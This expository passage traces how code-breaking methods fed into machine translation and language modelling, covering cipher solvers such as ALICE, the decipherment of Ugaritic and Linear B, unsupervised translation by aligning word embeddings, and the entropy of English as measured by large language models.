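They used a free translation website to find words that were still wrong. It didn't recognise ABSCHNITL, so they tried other final letters and found *Abschnitt* ("section"). The last symbol, a colon, doubles the consonant before it. By looking up a half-deciphered word in a dictionary, they found that another symbol stood for the letters *sch*. Finally, people who knew German well corrected the remaining spellings. Eight large symbols seem to stand for whole words, such as the names of the group and its members.

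The book describes the rites of a secret society. A doorkeeper leads the candidate to the master's table, where the master asks whether he wants to join, and whether he will obey the rules and keep the society's secrets. Stockholm University's *The Copiale Cipher* now has the whole text in German and English, along with other documents from the society, whose members called themselves Oculists. The team worked out the key from 16 pages and it worked for the rest of the book, so the solution is beyond doubt by Shannon's standard.

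*Wired UK* reported that the researchers had used statistical translation techniques like those in Google Translate. Language Log's *Translation as cryptography as translation* (2012) set that report beside Weaver's letter to Wiener. In the comments, one reader objected that this was cryptology, not machine translation, and another that the team would have failed if the book had been in Navajo. They were right about Copiale. The code-breaking recovered a German text, and translating it into English was a separate job, as Friedman had taught. Its people and methods did link the project to translation research. Knight was an expert on machine translation, and the program that tried 43 languages used the same EM algorithm as IBM's models. But that program contributed only a faint hint that the language was German. The rest of the solution came from clustering, tables of letter sequences and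 people's knowledge of German.

### Neural cipher solvers

Researchers have since trained neural networks to solve ciphers, with mixed results. In 2018 one group broke the Vigenère cipher with a generative adversarial network, in which one network imitates real text and another is trained to distinguish the imitations from real text. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeated keyword. With the keyword CAT, the shifts are 2, 0 and 19 places, repeating, so "attackatdawn" becomes "ctmccdctwcwg".

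The network assumed an unlimited supply of ciphertext. Stamp, Di Troia and colleagues (2018), in *Hidden Markov Models for Vigenère Cryptanalysis*, showed that hidden Markov models, an older method, need very little. They trained models with two states, three states and so on. When the number of states matched the length of the keyword, the model learned to move through its states in a fixed cycle. Each state then held the letter frequencies of English, shifted according to one letter of the keyword, which revealed the keyword. With 100 random starts, recovering a two-letter keyword took 175 letters of ciphertext and a six-letter one took 1,400.

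They also tried Friedman's index of coincidence, which gives an estimate of the keyword's length:

0.0271 / (index of the ciphertext − 0.0385).

The estimate was 9.9 for the seven-letter keyword ZOMBIES and 3.6 for the five-letter NEVER, while the hidden Markov model got both right. The comparison with the neural network is less direct, because Stamp and colleagues took its requirements from the published description and did not test it on short messages. They also tried only one keyword of each length.

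The strongest results on simple substitution come from ALICE, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Shen and Smith (2025) trained it on about half a million English quotations, each paired with a copy enciphered with a random key, and tested it only on new ciphertexts in new keys. On messages shorter than 128 characters it got 1.09 per cent of the characters wrong, compared with 7.68 per cent for the best earlier system. (These rates count spaces and punctuation, which the cipher leaves unchanged.) On longer messages it made almost no errors, but several older systems had made none.

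| Length of message | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|
| Under 32 characters | 5.9% |
| 32 to 64 characters | 0% |
| Over 64 characters | 0% |

The drop at around 30 characters fits Shannon's estimate of 27 letters. Shen and Smith give a shorter example, "Simplicity saves strength", which has 23 letters. ALICE returned "Simplicity soues strength". ChatGPT, running GPT-5, first gave up and then answered "Understand your limits", whose words are not all the right length. This was one very short puzzle in 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models.

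Shen and Smith also varied the number of keys in the training data. With 1,000 keys, the network did well on those keys but poorly on new ones, while with 1,500 it could solve messages in almost any key. That is a tiny fraction of the possible keys, so the network must have learned a general way of solving ciphers. Its early layers mostly get the letter frequencies right and later layers form words, which is much the same order people follow when they solve cryptograms.

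Unlike Knight's programs, ALICE has no separate language model and channel model. It learns from pairs of ciphertext and plaintext, as a neural translator learns from parallel text. The supply of pairs is unlimited because anyone can encipher English with a random key, but nobody can generate such pairs for an unread language.

A version trained on seven languages, including Latin, deciphered a page of the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century book of enciphered Latin, with an average error of 2.8 per cent of characters, compared with 4.1 per cent for the best earlier result. Another researcher's program had already deciphered the book in 2017. Shen and Smith enciphered the known Latin again, so the network's input contained no errors from copying the handwriting. The error varied between 0 and 6.25 per cent depending on which number they happened to assign to each symbol.

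Homophonic ciphers remain harder. According to *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi, 2026), the main successes have come from programs that change a trial key a little at a time and score the result with a language model. One such program, which sometimes accepts a worse key to avoid getting stuck, helped to decipher letters that Mary, Queen of Scots, wrote between 1578 and 1584. Researchers published the letters in 2023.

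Bruton and colleagues trained a neural network on enciphered English and Swedish texts from 1500 to 1899. It scored nearly perfectly, even on 50-letter messages with simulated copying errors. But every message drew on the same pool of number codes, in which each code always stood for the same letter. The training pairs therefore contained the key, and the network's task was closer to decryption than to code-breaking. On messages in codes from outside the pool, it scored at most 0.08 out of 1. The researchers present this as useful. Diplomats often reused parts of one large key, so an archivist who has the key can train such a network and run it on unread letters to find which ones use it.

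### Lost scripts and their relatives

Ciphers usually hide text in a known language. The language of an ancient script may be lost, and deciphering the script then depends on finding a related language that is known.

In the late 1920s archaeologists in Syria found clay tablets in an unknown script with thirty signs, few enough for an alphabet. The location suggested that the language was Semitic and related to Hebrew. Hans Bauer, a German cryptographer and scholar of Semitic languages, identified two letters by comparing common prefixes and suffixes with Hebrew ones. He then guessed that a word on an axe meant "axe". He got the meaning right, but Édouard Dhorme, another Semitic scholar and cryptographer, had to correct the sounds. By 1932 scholars could read the language, now called Ugaritic.

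Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, tried to reproduce this with a program. They explain the reasoning with an imaginary lost language close to English but written in digits. Its texts contain 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two both start with 152, then end in 34 and 5. If these are the English endings *-ed* and *-s*, then 3 is e, 4 is d and 5 is s. That turns 4352 into "des" followed by an unknown letter, so the word is probably "desk" and 2 is k. Then 15234 becomes an unknown letter followed by "sked", which must be "asked".

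Their program divides each Ugaritic word into a prefix, a stem and a suffix, and looks for a Hebrew counterpart to each part. It assigns a higher probability to solutions in which the same parts match repeatedly and each letter corresponds to only one or two letters in the other alphabet. It matched 29 of the 30 letters correctly and found the right Hebrew word for 60 per cent of the Ugaritic words with a Hebrew cognate (a word of the same origin). Knight's earlier letter-by-letter method matched 22 letters and found 29 per cent of the cognates.

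The program had a great deal of help. Its creators gave it a Hebrew word list already divided into stems and endings, clean transcriptions with the gaps between words marked and, most importantly, the knowledge that the related language was Hebrew. According to MIT News, only about a third of Ugaritic words have Hebrew cognates, so the program found the right counterpart for roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Benjamin Snyder said that its wrong answers were often out by a single letter. Andrew Robinson, who had written in a book on undeciphered scripts that computers lacked the necessary "logic and intuition", told MIT News that the paper did not persuade him the work would lead to automatic decipherment of scripts nobody can read.

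In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay used a neural network to do the matching, and improved on the earlier result for Ugaritic by about five and a half percentage points. They also tried Linear B, which the architect Michael Ventris had deciphered in 1952. The program found the right Greek counterpart for 67.3 per cent of the words that had one. Linear B was harder than Ugaritic because its signs stand for syllables, while Greek letters stand for single sounds. Again the researchers chose the related language for the program. Ventris had not known at the start that the tablets were in Greek, and finding that out was a large part of his achievement.

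Linear A, an older script from Crete, has no known related language to help scholars decipher it. In *Deciphering Aegean and Cypriot Scripts*, Braović et al. (2024) put it in a different class from Linear B. Most of its signs are known because the two scripts are related, but its language is unknown. Scholars can therefore read Linear A aloud, at least approximately, using the sounds of Linear B, but they can't understand it. With other Aegean writing, such as the Phaistos Disk and Cretan hieroglyphs, researchers know neither the language nor most of the signs.

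Linear A has no known language from which to estimate P(p), the probability of the plaintext in the noisy-channel rule. Every program described here scores its guesses against a known language, either the language of the plaintext or a close relative. By Shannon's formula, a code-breaker who knows only the plaintext's alphabet cannot solve a cipher, however long the text. More tablets would help scholars find patterns but would not by themselves supply a language to compare with.

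A program could try every known language in turn, as Knight and colleagues did with 80 languages. But this method always ranks some language first, even when the right one is not on the list. In their test, the hidden language was Spanish, and Kurdish, which is only distantly related to it, scored almost as well as Portuguese. The top-ranked language must therefore also produce readable text, and Kurdish produced nonsense.

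Knight and colleagues also tried decipherment without knowledge of any particular language. They had a program sort the letters of *Don Quixote* into vowels and consonants, with no information about Spanish. It separated the two groups correctly but swapped their labels. When they added some facts about syllables that hold across languages, such as a preference for starting a syllable with a consonant, the labels came out right. This method would add little for Linear A, because the signs it shares with Linear B already have approximate sounds.

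## 2011–2026: Translation without parallel texts and the search for a structure common to all languages

IBM's program learned from translated sentences, so its success did not test Weaver's idea of translating without them. Ravi and Knight made the first serious attempt to do so in *Deciphering Foreign Language* (2011), which quoted his letter and treated Spanish as English in code.

IBM's training procedure searched for the translation probabilities that best explained each French sentence, given the English sentence beside it. Ravi and Knight had no English sentence to put beside the Spanish, so they added up the probabilities for every English sentence there might have been:

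P(f) = the sum, over every English sentence e, of P(e) × P(f given e).

They then searched for the translation probabilities that made the whole Spanish text most probable. P(e) is a language model built from unrelated English text. IBM had used its language model only to choose between candidate translations, but here it is almost the only source of information about what the Spanish words mean. A set of probabilities that translates *perro* as "dog" scores higher than one that translates it as "Thursday", because it turns Spanish sentences into more probable English.

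### Spanish as a cipher

They began with a simpler problem, a cipher that replaces each English word with the same code number throughout. The message had 102,000 words, 3,397 of them different. Ordinary EM needed more memory than they had, because it keeps a probability for every pairing of a code number with an English word. One solution was to run EM on the 100 most common words, fix the matches that were fairly certain, and add more words in stages. The other started from a complete guess at the message and went through it 2,000 times, choosing a new English word at each position at random but favouring words that fitted. To save time, it considered only the 100 words most likely to occur between the two neighbouring words.

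The second method got 82.5 per cent of the words right. Most of its mistakes replaced a word with another of the same kind, such as "three brothers living here?" for "three families living here?" By the rough estimate in the discussion of Weaver's idea, 20,000 words of text should be enough to solve a word code with a vocabulary of 10,000. Ravi and Knight had five times as much text and a smaller vocabulary, but their language model was limited to three words at a time and their search was not exhaustive.

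For Spanish, the channel model also let words appear, disappear or swap places with a neighbour. The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with a human one.

| Test | Different Spanish words | BLEU, trained on parallel text | BLEU, deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time expressions ("the last three years") | 269 | 88.0 | 48.7 |
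| Film subtitles | 562 | 63.6 | 19.3 |

Both tests were easy. The subtitles included only sentences that occurred more than ten times in the collection, and the best scores came from a language model that allowed only complete sentences from its training data. The time expressions fit Weaver's idea that a foreign text is really English in code, because Ravi and Knight had made the Spanish ones by running English phrases through Google Translate and correcting the results.

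They also found that, for time expressions, 10,000 untranslated Spanish phrases were about as useful as 200 to 500 translated pairs, and that adding more made little difference.

### Rotating one language onto another

Later researchers replaced the table of word pairs with embeddings, which represent each word by its position in a space. A program learns the positions from the words that occur nearby in ordinary text, so words used in similar contexts end up close together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these spaces look alike in different languages, even English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to learn how to map one language's space onto another's. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned such a mapping without any known word pairs.

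A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "car" lie at compass bearings of 10°, 30° and 100°, and three unidentified Spanish words lie at 70°, 90° and 160°. Only a 60° turn of the English map puts every English word on top of a Spanish one, so the Spanish words must be *gato*, *perro* and *coche*, in that order. If the words were evenly spaced around the compass, three different turns would fit equally well.

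The real spaces had 300 dimensions and 200,000 words each, and the method had four steps:

- Train embeddings separately on each language's Wikipedia.
- Find a rough rotation. One network learns to distinguish rotated English points from Spanish ones, while the program adjusts the rotation to make that network's guesses as bad as possible. When the guesses are no better than chance, the two clouds of points roughly coincide.
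- Refine it. Among the common words, take the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour. Treat them as a dictionary and calculate the rotation that fits them best, for which there is an exact formula.
- Correct for "hubs", words that lie close to a great many others and would otherwise turn up as the translation of too many words.

The correction scores a pair of words x and y as 2 × cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y), where cos measures how similar the directions of the two word vectors are, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose r(x) is 0.60. A hub with a similarity of 0.70 to x and an r of 0.65 scores 0.15. A more isolated word with a similarity of 0.66 and an r of 0.50 scores 0.22, so the method chooses it as the translation.

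Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 words in each language pair and counted how often the top-ranked word was a correct translation:

| From English into | With 5,000 known words | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

In code-breaking terms, the rotation is the key. It has 44,850 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 200,000 entries in a word-by-word key, and once it has been worked out from common words, it can translate rare ones too. This works only if the two spaces have nearly the same shape.

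### From words to sentences

Two groups used such dictionaries to build full translation systems in late 2017. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) started with a word-by-word translator, which produces text like "the cat black sleeps", and improved it with two kinds of training.

In denoising, the program drops about a tenth of the words from a real sentence and moves others by up to three places, and the network learns to restore the original. A word-by-word translation looks much like one of these damaged sentences, so the same training helps the network correct it.

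In back-translation, the current system translates real French into poor English, and the program then trains an English-to-French system on the resulting pairs. For example, "The cat black sleeps" becomes a training input with *le chat noir dort* as the correct output. The input may be bad, but the output is always real French, so the new system improves on the one that made its training data. The program does the same in the other direction and repeats the cycle. Like EM, back-translation alternates between guessing the missing half of the data and learning from the guesses.

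Lample and colleagues also used a single encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, for both languages. They trained it so that another network could not tell from its output which language it had read. The encoder therefore had to represent both languages in a common form, like the shared basement in Weaver's metaphor.

On a standard test of news articles, this system scored 15.1 BLEU from English into French. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017) also used denoising and back-translation in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, and scored 15.6 from French into English. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) returned to the older phrase-based design and the noisy-channel rule, and built the first phrase table from aligned embeddings. Their system scored 17.5 from French into English before any back-translation and 27.2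 after four rounds. It scored 28.1 from English into French, about the same as a phrase-based system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

The unsupervised system in Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2019) scored 22.5 BLEU from English into German. The winner of the 2014 competition, which was trained on parallel text, had scored half a point less on the same test.

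Lample, Ott and colleagues knew about the code-breaking approach, since they call Ravi and Knight's work pioneering. But most of the methods that made the new systems work came from elsewhere. Embeddings came from neural network research, and other translation researchers had devised back-translation to get more out of small parallel texts.

### Do languages have the same shape?

The first results covered mainly languages with plenty of text, and most of them were European. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran Conneau and colleagues' program on others. They also tried giving it a small hint, the words that happen to have the same spelling in both languages, such as names:

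| From English into | No help | Hint from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

The shapes differed even between closely related languages. A graph linking each of the ten most common English nouns to its nearest neighbour did not match the graph for their German translations. The more two languages' graphs differed, the worse the program did.

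The failures for Greek, Finnish and Estonian also happened because the program usually missed a usable rotation, just as EM can miss the right key to a cipher. The hint helped, which it could not have done if the spaces had nothing in common, because the program still had to find a single rotation for the whole vocabulary. About one run in ten also succeeded without the hint. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports that such methods get 0 per cent on many distant pairs, including English and Japanese. It reaches a similar diagnosis, that the first rough dictionary has to reach a minimum quality before the program can improve it.

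Two years later, in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, the same three researchers attributed poor alignment more to the training text than to the languages themselves (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020). They trained Spanish embeddings on as little text as the smaller languages have, and found them as hard to align with English as Quechua embeddings. Spanish had outscored Basque by 0.291 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching the two languages for factors such as the amount of text, and stripping off word endings, cut the gap to 0.129. Because the researchers supplied at least 1,000 known word pairs, their result concerns the shapes of the spaces, not the difficulty of finding the rotation. It suggests that the spaces become more alike with more training, though some difference between languages remains.

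But more text did not always help. Søgaard and colleagues had also tried 1.7 billion words of Finnish, and without hints the program still got nothing right.

Subject matter made the biggest difference. With English text from one field and Spanish from another, chosen from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, the accuracy Søgaard and colleagues measured fell almost to zero. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, found the same for whole sentences:

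| Training text | French to English, BLEU | Russian to English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Translated United Nations documents, with the pairing | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same documents, without the pairing | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different United Nations documents on each side | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| United Nations documents on one side, English web pages on the other | 3.9 | 0.7 |

The second and third rows are strong evidence for Weaver, since hiding the pairing lowered the scores by only a few points. The last row shows how much this depended on the texts in both languages covering the same subjects. The French result in that row was partly bad luck, because a second run scored 17.4. Of ten attempts to build the French dictionary, five failed completely and five worked moderately well.

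For Sinhala and Nepali, which have little parallel text and so needed the method, the scores were 0.2 and 0.4. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tried a different design that started from a network trained on plain text in both languages. It scored 1.5 from Chinese into English and 0.6 from Gujarati, compared with 26.2 and 9.9 for systems trained on parallel text. Even for German, a system trained on 50,000 sentence pairs, supplemented by back-translation, did better than one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language. The unsupervised German system improved very little after the first five million sentences, so its problem was not a shortage of text.

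### A theory for whales

Aron (2011), writing in *New Scientist*, asked whether Ravi and Knight's methods could translate an alien language. "Totally," said Ravi, who also suggested "dolphin-speak". Animals have no parallel texts like the United Nations documents, and whales do not talk about many human subjects, such as smartphones, so the assumption that both sides discuss the same things fails. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), working with Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, asked what could replace that assumption in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*.

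They assume there is a correct translation, the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. If English has no words for a remark about sonar, she might say "something about echolocation". This assumption sets aside Booth's objection that a text has many good translations. They also assume an English language model that can rate how plausible a proposed translation is, perhaps when given a description of whales' lives. The program then searches a family of possible translators for the one whose output, over all the recorded messages, is most plausible.

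One of their two examples uses invented facts about which animals eat which. The English text says that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The Welsh text is *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, so it means "shark". *Eog* is the other animal in a sentence with *siarc*, so it is "salmon", and *bennog* must be "herring". A reader who knows no Welsh can work this out from knowing that both texts describe the same food chain.

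In this model, errors can remain no matter how much Welsh is available, because two animals might have the same pattern of eating and being eaten. Such ties become less likely as the number of facts about each animal rises, so a complicated language is easier to decipher than a simple one.

The other model makes no assumption about grammar. It supposes that a fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". A rough version of the argument goes like this. A wrong translator that garbles a fraction ε of m messages produces εm wrong translations, and each one has a chance α of being nonsense. The translator escapes detection with a probability of about (1 − α)^(εm). With K possible translators, the code-breaker can expect to have eliminated all those as bad as this when

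ε ≈ ln K / (αm).

This is essentially Shannon's unicity distance, where ln K corresponds to the size of the key and α to the redundancy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a careful version and show that no method can do much better in general. They conclude that translation without parallel text may not need far more data than translation with it.

The formula also shows how far researchers are from translating whale communication. Project CETI's best-known result, published in 2024, was based on nearly 9,000 codas, the short bursts of clicks that sperm whales exchange. It showed that whales combine different rhythms and tempos with smaller variations, which gives them many more distinct signals than people had thought. This is encouraging because the theory favours complex languages, but the meaning of the signals is still unknown. If each coda counts as a whole message, α is a tenth and the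 target error rate is 5 per cent, then ln K can be at most 0.05 × 0.1 × 9,000 = 45, or 65 bits. A simple substitution cipher has a key of 88 bits, and a translator from whale to English would surely need a much longer one.

The theory is also limited because it covers what the data can determine but not how long a program would take to find the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues tested it only on small artificial languages. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the signalling systems that AI agents develop among themselves, a case between these languages and whale communication. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that a fluent translation would not show that the translator is correct, since two beings could talk through a faulty one and both find the conversation natural.

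### Translating between machines

Matching shapes has worked very well on embeddings of whole texts. Different companies' models turn the same document into different lists of numbers, so lists from two models can't be compared directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to convert one model's lists into another's without using any document embedded by both. The converted list was closest to the right document's list 99 per cent of the time for one pair of models and 95 per cent for another. An older matching technique almost never found the right document. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) does the conversion with linear maps, the family that includes Conneau and colleagues' rotation.

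Jha and colleagues call the intermediate space a "universal language of text encoders", which is very close to Weaver's phrase for the basement. The space can also be used for code-breaking, since someone who steals a database of embeddings could use it to infer what the documents were about. It is weak evidence about human languages, because the models had learned from similar kinds of text, and so it is not very surprising that they organised it in similar ways.

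### Inside multilingual models

Large language models learn from text in many languages at once, so researchers can look inside them for a common representation. A model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied that conversion to the earlier layers of Meta's Llama 2 models. They used prompts with only one right answer, such as a French word to translate into Chinese. When the word was *fleur*, the middle layers favoured "flower", although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese character overtook it only near the last layer.

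The obvious explanation is that about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text was English. Chengzhi Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on much more Japanese passed through Japanese as well as English. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers work with concepts, which in these models lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not claim that the models translate everything into English first.

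In 2025 Anthropic found more direct evidence of concepts shared between languages in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features each time, including ones for smallness and opposites. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The larger of two models they compared shared more of its features between languages.

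These models have something like Weaver's basement, a structure shared across languages, but training may have created it. A network with limited capacity can handle fifty languages more efficiently by storing each fact once, and its training text includes many translations. The embeddings of 2017 are better evidence that the languages already had something in common, because researchers trained them on each language separately. That evidence is strong for English and Spanish but much weaker for English and Finnish.

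The experiments fit the explanation that languages look alike when people use them to write about the same things. This is a more modest explanation than Weaver's, which attributed the resemblance to shared biology and needs. Translation between French and English got worse when the subject matter on one side changed, more so than when Russian replaced French. Llama 2 also complicates Weaver's preference for the image of a basement common to all languages over that of coded English, because the common level in a model trained mostly on English is itself partly English.

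## 2003–2026: What large language models inherited from the code-breakers

Large language models do the same basic job as Shannon's tables of 1945. Given some text, they assign a probability to every possible next symbol. Their symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, four or five characters long on average. This is how they compare with Shannon's word-pair model:

| | Shannon's word pairs | A large language model |
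|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The next word | The next token |
| Looks back | One word | Thousands of tokens |
| Gets its probabilities from | Counts in books | A neural network fitted to a huge amount of text |
| A sequence it has never met | Probability zero, without smoothing | Always some probability |
| Writes by | Drawing each word at random, according to the probabilities | Drawing each token in the same way |

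A table of word pairs has a separate entry for each pair, so it learns nothing about "purple horse" from "purple cow". A neural network calculates all its probabilities from one shared set of numbers (1.23 billion of them in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2), so evidence about one phrase changes its predictions for similar ones.

Chatbots draw their tokens with random numbers, much as Shannon drew his words by turning to random pages. Most have a "temperature" setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 squares them and gives 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. At a temperature of zero, the chatbot always takes the most probable token. Knight's group did much the same as lowering the temperature when they cubed the channel model's probabilities in their cipher program.

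Chatbots also have further training, in which developers reward good answers. Shannon's models had nothing like it.

### From loss to bits per character

During training, a program shows the network real text and adjusts its numbers to lower the loss, which is the average of −log P(the token that came next). This is the model's cross-entropy on that text. Programmers usually take natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and count per token. To compare a model with Shannon's figures, *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses the conversion

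bits per character = loss per token / (characters per token × ln 2).

The number of characters per token depends on the model and the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 for one model on web pages. If such a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, dividing by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.89 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.79 gives 0.60 bits per character. Its perplexity, the IBM speech group's measure, is e^2.0, or 7.4.

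Perplexity per token can mislead when two models divide text into tokens differently. At 0.6 bits per character, a model that averages four characters per token has a perplexity of 5.3, and one that averages five has a perplexity of 8, though they predict the text equally well.

### Prediction as compression

In Shannon's guessing game, a subject's identical twin could rebuild a passage from the number of guesses the subject needed for each letter. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, does the same with binary digits instead of guess counts and a program instead of the twins.

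The program starts with the line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a stretch as long as its probability. In Shannon's four-letter language, A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, C gets 0.75 to 0.875 and D gets the rest. To encode BA, the program takes B's stretch and divides it in the same proportions, so that A gets 0.5 to 0.625. All binary numbers beginning 0.100 lie in this stretch, so the digits 100 identify the message. Shannon's telegraph code gives the same digits, 10 for B and 0 for A. The stretch is 1/8 long, and in general a stretch of length p takes about −log₂ p digits.

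With a language model the proportions change at every step, because each prediction depends on the text so far. The compressed length is then approximately

−log₂ P(x_1) − log₂ P(x_2 given x_1) − log₂ P(x_3 given x_1 and x_2) − …

which, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, is the model's cross-entropy on the text. A token with a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 of a digit, so ten of them together cost less than two digits. Lowering the loss and shortening the file are the same task. For this reason Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the usual training of language models as an attempt at maximum compression.

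Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compresses text far better than standard programs such as gzip. But the receiver needs a copy of the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) therefore adds the size of the model to the size of the compressed text. By that measure, gzip is far better than Chinchilla at compressing a single book.

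Compression is more useful for measuring models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rise almost linearly as the models compress text better. It traces the link between prediction and compression to Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951, which used the measure of information he had already worked out for ciphers in his 1945 report.

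### The entropy of English since 1951

A predictor's cross-entropy can never be lower than the true entropy of the text, so a better predictor gives a tighter upper limit on that entropy. Researchers have been lowering the limit since Shannon's guessing game.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next letter instead of guessing it. The subjects divided their money among 27 symbols, and the bet on the right one paid 27 to 1. Someone who puts a fraction p of the money on the right symbol ends up with 27p times as much, so the growth of the money shows how much probability the subject gave to the truth. After n symbols, starting from one dollar and ending with S, the estimate is

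log₂ 27 − (log₂ S) / n.

In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used a trigram model over words. In 2018 Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii used neural networks and extrapolated how the networks would score with unlimited training text and context. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA, and in 2025 Scheibner and colleagues compared four later models.

| Year | Predictor | Bits per character |
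|---|---|---|
| 1951 | A person guessing, with about 100 letters of context (Shannon) | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| 1978 | People betting (Cover and King) | About 1.3 |
| 1992 | Word trigrams (Brown and colleagues) | 1.75 |
| 2018 | Neural networks, extrapolated (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii) | 1.12 |
| 2023 | LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (Valmeekam and colleagues) | 0.71 |
| 2025 | Four models, with up to 10,000 characters of context (Scheibner and colleagues) | About 0.5 |

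The trigram model did worse than people because it could look back only two words. The figures also differ because the researchers used different texts and alphabets. Shannon used 27 symbols, while Scheibner and colleagues used 93, and the added capitals and punctuation give a model more to predict. Poetry took significantly more bits than web pages or Wikipedia. Some of the improvement may also come from memorization, since Valmeekam and colleagues used text from Wikipedia, which was part of LLaMA's training data. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between kinds of text came from the writing or from what the models had already read.

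Shannon thought that the entropy per character of English levelled off after about 100 letters of context. Using a language model, Scheibner and colleagues found that on web pages it was still falling at 10,000 characters of context. About half of the fall came from tokens that became almost certain once the model had seen enough of the document. They checked the result without a model by counting how often each pair of characters occurs a fixed distance apart, and found small correlations between characters thousands of places apart. Their results are consistent with Wolfgang Hilberg's conjecture that the entropy per character keeps falling towards zero as texts get longer. If so, "the entropy of English" is not a single number but depends on the length of the text.

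If the entropy of English is half a bit per character, its redundancy is about 4.2 bits per letter, and Shannon's uncorrected formula gives a unicity distance of 21 letters for simple substitution, compared with 38 on his 1945 figures. But a 21-letter message doesn't provide the 10,000 characters of context behind that entropy estimate. The four models also disagreed most at under 100 characters, which Scheibner and colleagues connect with training that rewards predicting long texts. Large language models have greatly lowered the estimated entropy of English, but that makes little difference to someone solving a short cryptogram.

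### Ancestors outside code-breaking

Shannon's tables treat words as arbitrary symbols, like those in a cipher, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "Thursday". Linguists contributed the idea that a word's neighbours reveal something about its meaning. Zellig Harris, an American who taught Chomsky, argued in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. He gave the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which appear in almost the same places, whereas "lawyer" does not. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Embeddings express this idea numerically. Weaver had made a similar proposal in 1949, to look at the words on either side of "fast", but he presented it separately from his remarks on cryptography.

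Neural networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells, which Weaver cited for its logic. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each number in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Four years later Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, trained a small network to predict the next word of simple sentences and found that it had learned to represent nouns and verbs differently. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites Elman and Yoshua Bengio, not Shannon, when it introduces next-word prediction.

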